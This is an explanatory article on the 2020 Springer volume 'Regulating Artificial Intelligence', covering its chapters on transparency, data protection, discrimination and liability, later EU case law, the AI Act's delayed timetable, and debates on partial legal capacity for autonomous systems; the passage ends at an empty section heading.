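# Regulating Artificial Intelligence (Springer 2020), edited by Thomas Wischmeyer and Timo Rademacher

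## What is the book, and what law did it start from?

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Springer, 2020), edited by Thomas Wischmeyer and Timo Rademacher, is a collection of sixteen chapters by legal scholars on how law governs artificial intelligence (AI) and how public bodies use AI to apply the law. Wischmeyer worked at the University of Bielefeld and Rademacher at the University of Hannover, and most of their contributors were German public lawyers too. They wrote in English, just before the European Union began to draft its AI Act, a general law that sets duties according to an AI system's risk. Hardly any law specific to AI existed yet, so they had to ask what older law could do about AI.

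The book is dated 2020, but Springer released the e-book on 29 November 2019 and the hardback on 10 December. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its White Paper on AI in February 2020 and its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. So where a chapter resembles a later EU rule, its author was not commenting on a draft.

The editors argue that regulating AI "affects the entire legal system" and therefore concerns every lawyer, not only specialists. Companies and governments now use AI for decisions with broad social effects, they say, and its growing complexity makes it harder to tell whether its use is lawful. Their claim could mean simply that cases involving AI will arise in every branch of law, which is hard to dispute. It could also mean that the answers should come mainly from those branches rather than from a single AI statute. The book's structure suggests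 this stronger reading, though the editors do not rule out new legislation and promise proposals for the areas that need it most.

The book opens with a chapter by Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem. The next five chapters deal with foundations, covering data protection, personal autonomy, transparency, discrimination and legal personality. The remaining ten, under the title "Governance of and Through Artificial Intelligence", cover individual sectors: social media, legal technology, administrative decisions under uncertainty, law enforcement, financial markets, public administration, taxation, healthcare (two chapters) and competition.

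### Machine learning, black boxes and two kinds of regulation

The contributors mostly use "AI" to mean machine learning, in which developers build a system by having it find statistical patterns in data instead of writing its rules by hand. If a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan using older programming methods, an employee writes down conditions, such as a minimum income and no earlier default, and the computer checks them. With machine learning, the bank supplies thousands of past loans and their results, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit those results. The bank then runs new applicants through the model, and may turn some down under a rule that nobody at the bank wrote and that quite possibly nobody can state.

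Lawyers and engineers call such a system a black box when they can see its outputs but cannot follow how it got from input to output. *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (Folberth, Jahnel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed scholars' proposals for regulating AI and found this problem "widely discussed". It troubles lawyers in particular because they usually test a decision by its reasons. A court reviewing a permit refusal wants to know which facts the authority relied on and which rule it applied. If the authority can say only that the applicant resembled earlier applicants in several hundred small ways, the court has little to review.

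The second part's title draws on a distinction between regulation of AI, which is law that governs AI systems, and regulation through AI, which is the use of AI systems to apply or enforce law. A ban on biased hiring software is regulation of AI, while a tax office that lets software choose which returns to audit is regulating through AI. Brigante (2021), in his review of the book for the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, quotes Christoph Krönke's chapter on social media, in which both occur across every kind of media rule. The same system can also involve both. A filter that deletes illegal posts enforces the law, and someone has to make sure that the filter itself is lawful.

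### The law in force in 2019

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May 2018. It allows companies and authorities to process personal data only on a legal ground, such as consent, a contract or a statute, and it gives people rights to information and access. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a statute permits it or the person has explicitly consented to it. The word "solely" matters because, read literally, it seems to exclude software that only advises a human decision-maker.

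The GDPR had constitutional law behind it. In 1983, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide in principle on the disclosure and use of their personal data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects personal data. Discrimination law contributed the idea of indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. This idea suits machine learning well because a model can disadvantage women or a minority without receiving sex or ethnicity as an input.

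Two German amendments of 2017 dealt more directly with the technology. The first changed the Cartel Act so that the authorities now consider network effects and a firm's access to data when they assess its power on a platform market. The second added section 35a to the Administrative Procedure Act. That section lets an authority issue an administrative act, meaning a binding decision in an individual case, entirely by automatic means, but only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The editors' summary of recent AI legislation mentions only one measure from outside Europe, a transparency bill in New York City.

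Apart from Article 22 and these amendments, almost none of this law dealt specifically with automated decisions. Folberth and colleagues found a consensus in journal articles from those years that existing rules were inadequate for AI. At least some of the book's contributors had more confidence in existing law. Alexander Tischbirek, for example, writes that discrimination law is "not powerless" against discriminatory systems.

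### Hoffmann-Riem's opening chapter

Hoffmann-Riem, who opened the subject, had an unusual background. He held a chair of public law in Hamburg from 1974 to 2008, ran the city's justice ministry for two years, and sat on the Federal Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2008. In his last months there, the court derived from the constitution a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, so he had seen as a judge how courts extend existing law to new technology.

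His chapter, according to Brigante, tries to set limits on a potentially unlimited subject. It distinguishes levels of impact and levels of governance, looks for gaps in current law, such as a lack of transparency, and assigns governments the task of designing suitable policy with private actors. The solutions it considers include hybrid regulation.

Hoffmann-Riem (2022), in *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* ("Law in the Pull of the Digital Transformation"), developed these ideas into an open-access book that draws on his earlier publications. He names three levels of impact: output, impact and outcome. In the usual language of governance research, the output is the decision or measure itself, the impact is its effect on the people it addresses, and the outcome is its longer-term effect on society. For the bank's model, the output is a refusal, the impact is that an applicant cannot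 buy a flat, and the outcome might be that a whole district slowly loses access to credit. The distinction matters because much of the law described above works on the first two levels. Article 22 gives a right to the refused applicant but not to the district, and perhaps no single applicant has suffered a wrong large enough to sue over.

He orders forms of governance by how much of the rule-making the state does itself. At one end, firms arrange their own conduct. The next forms are self-regulation by groups in society, hybrid rules with public and private elements, and commitments that firms make to avoid state sanctions. The last form is "regulated self-regulation", in which private bodies write or apply the detailed rules within a framework the state sets.

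Hoffmann-Riem argues that we cannot rely on the state alone, partly because of the difficulties he lists. Software and data have no physical form and cross borders easily, formerly separate fields are merging, nobody can foresee where development will go, and the systems work with correlations, not causes. A legislature that tries to settle every detail in advance will probably settle the wrong ones. He concludes that the law must also place duties on companies and that civil society needs secure ways to take part.

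Giving the largest technology companies a share in writing the rules could worsen problems that Hoffmann-Riem himself identifies. He describes these companies as quasi-monopolies, discusses platforms as "private legislators", and treats the unequal exchange between them and their users as a central problem. Folberth and colleagues report that most of the papers they reviewed judged pure self-regulation ineffective, and that some doubted the value of certificates where the certified firm's own commercial interest drives the process. Hoffmann-Riem does not propose pure self-regulation, so the objection applies to his proposal only where the state's framework is weak. A theory of governance cannot settle whether it is weak, because that depends on staff, deadlines and technical standards.

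In a preface dated November 2021, he called the regulatory proposals then before the EU legislature new but still insufficient. He returned to the subject in *Zur Reaktion des Rechts auf die digitale Transformation* (2024), where he uses the AI Act as an example and argues that regulation should respond to new relations of power as well as to an open technological future.

### The AI Act and its timetable

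The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits a few, including certain manipulative systems, social scoring and some remote biometric identification. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, data quality controls, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale, which the provider often carries out itself. Systems that talk to people or generate synthetic content are subject to disclosure duties. For most other systems, the Act relies on voluntary codes. Providers of general-purpose models, which can be used for many purposes, have separate duties.

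A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one.

This is much the same mixture that Hoffmann-Riem had recommended. Folberth and colleagues described the 2021 proposal as a hybrid framework with elements of "regulated self-regulation", because public authorities monitor the market while providers assess and certify most high-risk systems themselves. The similarity does not prove that Hoffmann-Riem influenced the proposal, since EU product-safety law had worked in a similar way for decades.

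The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before most were due to start. The table takes the new dates from that regulation and the dates for the rest of the Act from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
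| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, prohibited practices, duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, governance rules, penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including most duties of disclosure |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; duty to mark synthetic content, for generators on the market before August 2026 |
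| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Even under the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. But if the system is meant for public authorities, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

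The EU legislature attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards that tell providers how to comply, and of the national authorities and assessment procedures. This is fairly discouraging for hybrid regulation, because the Act leaves the technical detail to standards that industry experts largely write, and the public half of the scheme had to wait when those standards did not arrive. Because of the delay, the law the book started from still provides most of the regulation in policing, the courts, credit and medical devices in December 2026.

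A smaller change in the Omnibus supports the editors' claim about the whole legal system. It removes machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, and obliges the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The EU has thus chosen to regulate AI in machinery through the older branch of law.

### Reception

In the review, Brigante summarizes the book chapter by chapter, mostly by quotation, and rarely judges whether an argument succeeds. The journal also listed Rademacher as an associate editor at the time, so the review is more useful as a guide to the book's contents than as evidence of its quality.

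By November 2025 Springer had counted 157 citations and about 94,000 accesses for the volume. These totals show steady use, but they cover all sixteen chapters and don't show which ones people read or whether they agreed with them. Hoffmann-Riem's chapter, at least, was read outside German public law. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, a paper proposing a new model for thinking about AI and legal change, cites it as a recent legal treatment.

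The most systematic survey of the period does not include the book. Folberth and colleagues selected 73 articles from 4,370 search results from 2016 to 2020, but they considered only peer-reviewed journal articles in English and left out book chapters and most work on single sectors. Their comparison of the articles with the Commission's 2021 proposal is still a fair measure of what scholars were asking for. Many of the articles recommended a special agency for AI, which the Commission did not adopt. Many also recommended that affected people be told how a decision about them was made, but the proposal gave them no such right. Article 86 of the final Act does contain a right to an explanation.

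A 2026 German collection on the norms that govern AI starts from nearly the same premise as Wischmeyer and Rademacher, that AI regulation is not a self-contained field of technology law. Its contributors have the AI Act to work with, and study how it fits with data protection and financial market law. They also cover technical standardisation and research ethics, neither of which has its own chapter in the 2020 volume.

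## What can people demand when AI decides about them?

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a model's output. She may want the bank's reasons, object that it used her data at all, or suspect that the model treats women worse than men. Different branches of law handle these complaints, and the first part of the book has a chapter on each. But she will make little progress with any of them unless she learns something about what the model did. Wischmeyer's chapter on transparency is about getting that information.

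### Wischmeyer's argument on transparency

Wischmeyer thinks that transparency rules for AI are easier to design than people often assume, because the law has long dealt with human decision-makers, who are also partly opaque. Nobody can inspect what went on in an official's head when she refused a permit, and she may not fully know herself. The law instead requires her to hear the applicant, keep a file and write down her reasons, and it allows a court to review the decision.

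Some scholars, such as Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), reject the comparison between inscrutable AI and inscrutable humans. They suspect that people who make it are treating brain chemistry as something that could justify an official decision. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* replies that both camps agree that a legal explanation gives normative justifications, which a diagram of causes does not. That seems right as far as it goes, but scale is probably the bigger difference. An official with an odd prejudice decides a few hundred cases a year, and her colleagues may notice, while one model with an odd pattern can decide every case in the country.

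Wischmeyer acknowledges the technical problem, citing cases in which forensic experts from IBM and Tesla could not reconstruct why their own systems had malfunctioned. In a companion essay in German, *Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Begründungsarchitektur* (2020), he argues that only the individual computation is opaque. Experts understand the methods and the architecture, and they can measure precisely how well a system performs, so auditors can examine even a black box. One of his examples is the reinsurer Munich Re, which worked with a German research centre to check the data, algorithms and IT of a start-up that detects fraudulent payments, and then offered the start-up insurance.

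According to Brigante's review in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, he also separates access to information from explanation and calls the distinction important for future rules. Access means obtaining material such as source code, training data or test results, while explanation means understanding why a decision turned out as it did. The original New York City bill concentrated on access and would have made agencies publish source code, but the law the council passed only set up a task force. Most residents would have learned very little from a machine-learning system's code anyway, because it mainly describes how the training works and not what the model learned. A French law of 2016 goes further towards explanation. Authorities there must tell people, in intelligible form, how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and where they came from,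 how it weighted them, and what operations it carried out.

The French duty does not cover secrets that the law protects. In Wischmeyer's view, public authorities must justify secrecy because democracy and the rule of law already commit the state to openness. Companies have fundamental rights, so the legislature must justify making them disclose information. But he thinks companies' interests will hardly ever prevail completely, given the public interests at stake and the risks of the technology. Companies that run something like a public square, or hold similar power, should expect stricter duties.

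Wischmeyer uses the duty to give reasons to work out what an explanation has to achieve. This duty falls mainly on public authorities, but he believes its purposes also apply to private decisions. Having to give reasons makes the decision-maker argue within the law. The reasons also help the person affected judge whether a challenge is worth the trouble, and they give a court something to review. They have never been a full list of causes, and an official's written reasons will leave out any hidden motives. By this standard, an explanation of the bank's refusal is good enough if the woman can use it to contest the decision or improve her chances next time, even if she still understands little of how the model works.

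### A counterfactual explanation, worked through

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for an automated decision to come out otherwise. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2018 as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box, and Wischmeyer discusses its uses and limits.

In an example with invented figures, the woman earns 30,000 euros a year and has one late payment on her record. The bank's software reruns the model with higher incomes and the rest of her data unchanged. The result is still a refusal at 32,000 and 34,000 euros, but an approval at 36,000. The bank can then tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 36,000 euros. If *f* is the model, *x* her data and *t* the score that the bank requires, the software looks for the data *x′* closest to *x* for which *f(x′) ≥ t*. The software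 only has to run *f*, so nobody needs to understand how the model works.

There may be several such answers. The model might also have accepted her at 30,000 euros without the late payment. Wachter and her colleagues concede that a single counterfactual may point to something the person cannot change, even though changing something else would have helped, and they suggest giving several. Somebody also has to decide what "closest" means, for example whether a difference of 6,000 euros is bigger or smaller than one late payment. The bank chooses the measure, so it has some control over which true explanation she hears.

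The statement about 36,000 euros does not show the applicant how the system works. She cannot tell how much income matters in general, or whether the same income would be enough for her neighbour. The statement does not reveal bias either. Suppose that men with otherwise identical files get the loan at 33,000 euros. Every applicant still receives a correct explanation, and nobody notices the difference until someone collects many explanations and compares those given to men and women. Wischmeyer quotes Wachter and her colleagues, who admit that counterfactuals do not supply this kind of statistical evidence.

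Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, objects more generally that counterfactuals and transparency promise to empower individuals but create problematic relations of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. She wants explanations that the public can understand and that cover the system as a whole, including who bears its burdens and who is responsible for that distribution. The example of the invented bank supports her view, since the fault there is invisible in any single case.

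### Credit scores before the courts

Wischmeyer reports that in 2014 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, required a credit-scoring company only to describe its system's design briefly and explain in the abstract how a high score relates to the chance of getting credit. The company did not have to explain the individual result. The ruling predates the GDPR, and the EU Court of Justice has since required considerably more.

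The EU Court of Justice first ruled on Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023 (C-634/21), in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A woman who had failed to get a loan wanted to know more about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was produced and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to tell her. The ruling partly resolves the problem with the word "solely" in Article 22, because a case stays within the rule even if a bank employee simply goes along with the score. Courts still have to decide how much reliance is "strong".

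The second case, Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court read this as a right to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. But a company may satisfy the duty by telling customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

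The two rulings fit Wischmeyer's chapter well. Like him, the judges distinguish disclosure from explanation, and they weigh business secrecy without treating it as decisive. But they leave the method of explanation fairly open. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, thinks that counterfactuals could suit the 2025 ruling, and compares them with other techniques. One of these, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a customer's file, runs them through the scoring model, and fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the results. Another, SHAP, starts from the average score and calculates how much each feature moved the customer's score away from it. If the average is 600 and the woman scored 540, SHAP might attribute −45 points to her income, −25 to the late payment and +10 to her long tenancy. Unlike the counterfactual, this gives her some information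 about the features' weights.

LIME assumes that the model behaves linearly close to the customer's data, and Langenbucher reports doubts about whether this assumption has a solid theoretical basis. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* makes a related criticism that lawyers argue over what the GDPR and the AI Act require while overlooking how hard it is to explain a model's outputs at all. Langenbucher also points out that a person can fully understand a decision and still find it unfair or unlawful.

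Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where no other EU law already grants such a right, so Langenbucher expects it mostly to fill gaps left by the GDPR. For example, it covers decisions that a human really makes with the help of AI, because it does not require the processing to be fully automated. But it covers only the high-risk uses in Annex III, and the EU has postponed the duties for these, so it is doubtful that anyone can do much with it yet. Borrowers may get more from the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. It entitles them to human intervention and a comprehensible explanation from the lender, but Langenbucher notes that it does not cover scoring agencies.

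### Does anyone have a right to decide over their data?

The woman's second complaint, that the bank should not have used her data at all, raises a constitutional problem. Poscher (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*, traces it to the German right to informational self-determination. The Federal Constitutional Court first conceived of this right rather like property, as if people owned their data. The Court has since largely dropped the comparison, but lawyers still apply the right in the same form. Each act of collecting, storing or combining data without consent counts as a separate infringement and needs its own justification. For example, the police commit one infringement when they scan a number plate and another when they check it against a list of stolen cars. This method doesn't work for machine learning, because nobody can say which data a model combined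 with which others, or how often.

Marsch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fundamental Right to Data Protection*, argues that EU law need not copy the German right. He says that if Article 8 of the EU Charter, on personal data, gave everyone such a right, it would largely prohibit public bodies from using AI. He prefers to read the article as requiring the legislature to regulate data processing in a way that protects fundamental rights as much as possible. Legislatures could then depart from parts of traditional data protection law and test new safeguards, which might work better, but they would need a comprehensive scheme that also takes account of processing by private companies.

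Marsch's reading fits poorly with the wording of Article 8, which begins by giving "everyone" a right, and with the case law. Poscher quotes a 2020 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice treated the retention of phone and location data as an interference whether or not it inconvenienced anybody. Under Marsch's reading, the woman could also no longer insist that each use of her data have its own justification. She would have to argue that the legislature's whole scheme protects her too little, which is surely a harder case to win.

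Poscher goes further and denies that data protection is a separate right. In his view, it extends the other fundamental rights, such as liberty, equality and free assembly, so that they already guard against abstract dangers. For example, the state may not freely collect data on people's religion, because it might later use the data to discriminate. In support, he points out that the EU Court of Justice always cites Article 8 together with another right. On this view, a court asks which rights an AI system endangers in the setting where people use it and whether the safeguards are adequate, and it does not need to trace every step inside the model.

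Poscher also wants the law to ignore everyday digital risks, as it ignores the risk that a healthy tree in a park will fall on somebody. His examples are persuasive, but they are easy cases. His university's alumni network would not give the law faculty the addresses of its own graduates, and his doctor had him sign a form so that assistants could call his name in the waiting room. Large collections of data are harder, because people often learn of the danger only after someone has found a new use for the data. The formal right that Poscher wants to abolish protects them until then.

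In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR itself, in a part of its Digital Omnibus separate from the one on AI. Under the proposal, whether information counts as personal data would depend on whether its holder has the means to identify the person. The proposal would also confirm that companies can rely on a legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful, and make clear that a contract can "require" such a decision even if a human could have made it. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged Parliament and the Council to reject the new definition of personal data. The regulation on AI that became law that summer did not contain these changes, which still seem to be under negotiation. Marsch's reading of Article 8 would allow the legislature to make such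 reforms only if new protection replaced the old, and the proposal contains little new protection.

### Discrimination and the need for data

For her third complaint, the woman would turn to discrimination law. Tischbirek traces discriminatory AI to three sources, including flawed data collection and flawed aggregation. As an example of flawed collection, he cites a New Zealand passport website that told an applicant of Asian descent to open his eyes, which may well have happened because the developers had used too few faces like his. Aggregation is flawed when a system sorts or combines the data badly, for example by judging people according to too crude a category.

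Tischbirek calls the third source normative unresponsiveness, and better data will not fix it. Women live longer than men on average, and insurers used to charge them different premiums. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this. A model that finds the difference in life expectancy has found a real pattern, but the law forbids insurers to use it, and nothing in the data shows that it is forbidden.

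Direct discrimination by an AI system is hard to prove because the claimant has to show that the protected characteristic caused the disadvantage. Tischbirek therefore relies on indirect discrimination, which starts from conspicuous correlations and does not require that proof. He traces the idea from the US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) to the EU Court of Justice's *Bilka* judgment (1986), about a department store that excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. If a hiring filter passes 60 of every 100 men and only 36 of every 100 comparable women, a claimant can start from those numbers without knowing what happened inside the model, and the employer then has to justify the filter.

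Much now depends on what counts as a justification. Philipp Hacker, whom Tischbirek cites for the opposite view, thinks economic grounds can justify a model fairly easily, at least where it uses a neutral feature that stands in for a protected one. If a bank can defend its model simply by showing that it predicts defaults well, the claimant's statistics will often get her past the first stage but no further.

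She also has to obtain the statistics. Tischbirek concludes that discrimination law depends on general knowledge about the lives of protected groups and should help to create it. Rademacher, the book's co-editor, describes this as a change of principle, from "my skin colour is nobody's business" to treating the production of knowledge as a public task. This change conflicts with data protection law, which tends towards collecting less data. A German bill on credit scoring, drafted before the change of government in 2025, takes the data protection approach and would bar scoring companies from using sensitive data. Langenbucher doubts that this helps unless the scoring model uses very few data points, because the model can infer sensitive facts from the remaining data.

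Article 10 of the AI Act goes a little way towards Tischbirek's position. It obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. As passed in 2024, it also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must restrict access, pass the data to nobody else and delete them afterwards. The permission covers the firm that builds the system, but not a bank that buys in its model or a claimant who wants figures for her lawsuit. In 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to firms that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category.

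Rademacher accepts that AI will need people's data but insists that nobody should tie the supply of data to incentives for good behaviour. Ernst's chapter on self-determination in the age of automated systems gives examples of businesses that do this, including life and health insurers, whose "vitality" programmes typically give customers discounts or rewards for sharing data on their exercise and habits. Joining is voluntary, but once most healthy customers have joined, the insurer may infer that the rest are less healthy, and staying out becomes expensive. According to Brigante's summary, Ernst examines the risks of such systems to self-determination, separates their direct from their indirect effects, and asks when the legislature should step in and whether it should use binding or softer rules. The GDPR does not help much with this pressure, because it mostly covers whether customers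 consented freely, not what happens to those who refuse.

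## Who is liable when AI causes harm, and how should companies that use it be supervised?

When an AI system injures someone or places an order nobody wanted, the people affected need to know who must pay. Under German private law, the answer usually depends on what a person did. A claim for damages normally requires that somebody acted intentionally or negligently, and a contract requires two parties who each declare that they want it. In his chapter, Jan-Erik Schirmer considers what lawyers should do when a machine has taken the person's place, and whether treating the machine as a legal subject would help.

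### The responsibility gap

Suppose a company stores a customer's paintings and its forklift driver carelessly crushes one. Under Section 278 of the German Civil Code, the company is liable for the driver's fault as if it were its own, even if it chose and supervised him well. Now suppose the forklift drives itself, using a model trained on data from other warehouses. The company maintained it properly and the manufacturer tested it as thoroughly as anyone could, but the forklift still crushes a painting. Because nobody was negligent, there is no fault to attribute to the company, and the customer may get nothing.

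Lawyers call it a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm or makes a declaration that existing law attributes to nobody. According to the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, Schirmer links this gap to an "autonomy risk", which arises because intelligent systems no longer behave deterministically and are therefore hard to predict. The University of Münster's *WP 1*, part of a research project on how lawyers humanise machines, examines one possible solution, which is to apply section 278 to machines by analogy. To find a forklift at fault, a court would need a standard of care, which most lawyers derive by comparing the machine with a human. The Münster researchers warn that this comparison can obscure what is special about artificial decisions. For example, a forklift may avoid all the mistakes of a tired driver but make one that no human driver would.

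Declarations have caused less trouble so far. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about an online flight booking, that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system. This is easy to accept for a booking form that follows fixed rules, but it is more of a fiction when software has chosen the supplier, negotiated the price and settled on terms its user never considered.

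### The idea of an electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider the bolder solution of treating "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" in the long run as electronic persons, responsible for making good the damage they cause. Kurki (2019) quotes the passage in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the resolution, according to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay that also opposes personhood for AI.

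Many critics objected that a machine cannot be responsible. In *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, Nida-Rümelin argues that responsibility requires some degree of reason, freedom and autonomy, and he does not expect even complex AI systems to have enough of these any time soon. But the law holds a limited company liable for its debts even though the company has no reason or freedom of its own.

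A more practical objection is that a liable party needs assets. If the forklift owns nothing, a judgment against it is worthless. Somebody would have to insure or fund it, and then the law might as well make that person liable directly. Mocanu (2022) reports in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* that the need for assets was the main reason the idea later lost support in the EU. By 2020 Parliament itself saw no need to give AI systems legal personality.

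Schirmer concedes more to Parliament than these critics do. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, he agrees that responsibility gaps exist and that legal personality would fill many of them, but he objects to its side effects, which he calls the "humanization trap". He argues that personality in Western legal systems is mainly a matter of morality, because morality requires the law to treat human beings, and to some extent their associations, as persons. Each person also has a presumptive claim to the rights that other persons have. If robots became persons, they would have the same legal standing as humans, and lawmakers would have to justify withholding any right from them, including worker protection and even constitutional rights.

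Company law makes this trap look less dangerous. A German company is a full legal person, yet it cannot marry or claim paid holiday, and the constitution gives it fundamental rights only where the nature of those rights allows. Courts draw these limits without much difficulty. Schirmer could reply that this is easy because the interests of the people behind a company explain which rights it needs. That seems fair, but most robots also have an owner whose interests could explain the same thing.

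### Partial legal capacity

Schirmer's alternative is *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, under which an entity counts as a legal subject only for the rights and duties that its function requires. German lawyers already use it for companies that their founders have set up but not yet registered. If the founders sign the articles of a limited company in March and the court registers it in May, the company is not yet a legal person in April. The law still lets it buy laptops or hire a first employee itself, because it could hardly get started otherwise. It cannot do anything for which the law requires registration.

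This reverses the burden of justification, because lawmakers have to justify each right they grant, rather than each right they withhold as they would for a full person. Schirmer compares this to the Bauhaus principle that form follows function. Lawmakers would not need to explain, for example, why a robot has no right to paid holiday, since its function does not require one.

He says today's autonomous systems function as "sophisticated servants". An autonomous car drives to take its passenger somewhere, and a trading algorithm trades for whoever deploys it. Both make their own decisions, but on someone else's behalf. He would recognise them as legal subjects only as far as this role requires, and he thinks this limited status could help with contracts and even in criminal law.

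A coffee order shows how this might work under the ordinary German rules on agency. A café owner lets a software agent restock her coffee and spend up to 2,000 euros per order. The agent compares suppliers, negotiates and orders 80 kilos for 1,600 euros. If the law treats the agent as a legal subject only for making declarations on its owner's behalf, the order is a valid declaration in her name and within the agent's authority. The contract binds her and the supplier, even though she didn't know about it. The agent itself doesn't own the coffee or owe the price. German law sets few requirements for agents, and even a sixteen-year-old can buy goods for an employer.

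If the agent orders coffee for 9,000 euros, however, it exceeds its authority, and the contract binds the owner only if she approves it or has given the supplier good reason to believe that the agent could spend so much. An adult human agent would normally have to perform the contract or pay damages, but the software has no money, so the supplier may bear the loss. Under the reasoning of the 2012 ruling, the order would count as the owner's own declaration, and she would probably have to pay. Partial capacity therefore moves some of the autonomy risk from the user to her trading partner. A legislature could prevent this by making users liable for everything their agents order, but that would leave users in roughly the same position as under the 2012 ruling.

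The proposal helps more in the case of the crushed painting. If the forklift counts as a servant whose fault the company must answer for, section 278 applies and the company pays. The forklift needs no assets of its own, so the proposal avoids the practical objection to electronic persons. The court still has to decide what carelessness means for a forklift. Schirmer admits that his solution may not be the best and recommends it partly because it gains time.

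### Replies to Schirmer

Mocanu doubts that partial capacity is an alternative to legal personhood. She relies on Kurki's bundle theory, which treats legal personhood as a cluster of separate elements, none of them necessary or sufficient. Passive elements protect their holder, and active ones let it perform legal acts. In commerce, an AI system can fall anywhere on a scale from tool to representative to independent legal person, depending on how much supervision it needs. On this theory, the café's software agent has a small bundle of active elements, and Mocanu thinks this could already amount to personhood.

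If she is right, Schirmer has shown that there was never a humanization trap to escape. Personhood does not have to include a full set of rights, and Parliament could have proposed electronic persons with only one or two. Mocanu also finds the bundle theory too vague, since nobody can say how many elements make a bundle. She prefers to treat personhood as a gradient, on which the kind of right matters as well as the number. But the choice of theory would probably make no difference to a judge deciding the café owner's case, because all three allow her to apply the same agency rules.

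Two of Mocanu's other points matter more in practice. A company's articles state its purpose, but often no binding document states what an AI system is for, so she suggests public registries of AI systems' functions. Registering a general-purpose model would be hard, because the same model may book travel and write code. She also recalls that the concept dates from the 1930s and was used to deprive Jews of their rights. Although it is harmless to require a functional justification for every right a machine holds, it would be monstrous to require one for human rights, so any statute that introduced the status for machines should explicitly limit it to them.

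Recent German work takes other approaches. Maatz (2025), in *Deanthropocentric Legal Subjectivity*, argues that when a machine extends a person's body or mind, the law should recognise the two together as a legal subject. He starts from a 1993 judgment in which the Federal Court of Justice awarded a man 25,000 marks for the destruction of his frozen sperm. The court treated this as bodily injury because the stored sperm still formed a "functional unit" with his body. Maatz reads the constitutional ruling on IT systems from Hoffmann-Riem's last months as a judge in the same way. His argument may suit a pacemaker or a phone full of private notes, but it does not fit machines such as forklifts, which do not extend anyone's personality. Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, returns to Parliament's idea and examines under what conditions the law might recognise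 AI systems as electronic persons in their own right.

Legislators have shown little interest in any of this. Pizzetti (2025) observes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the EU now treats even the most advanced AI systems as products.

### What the EU did instead

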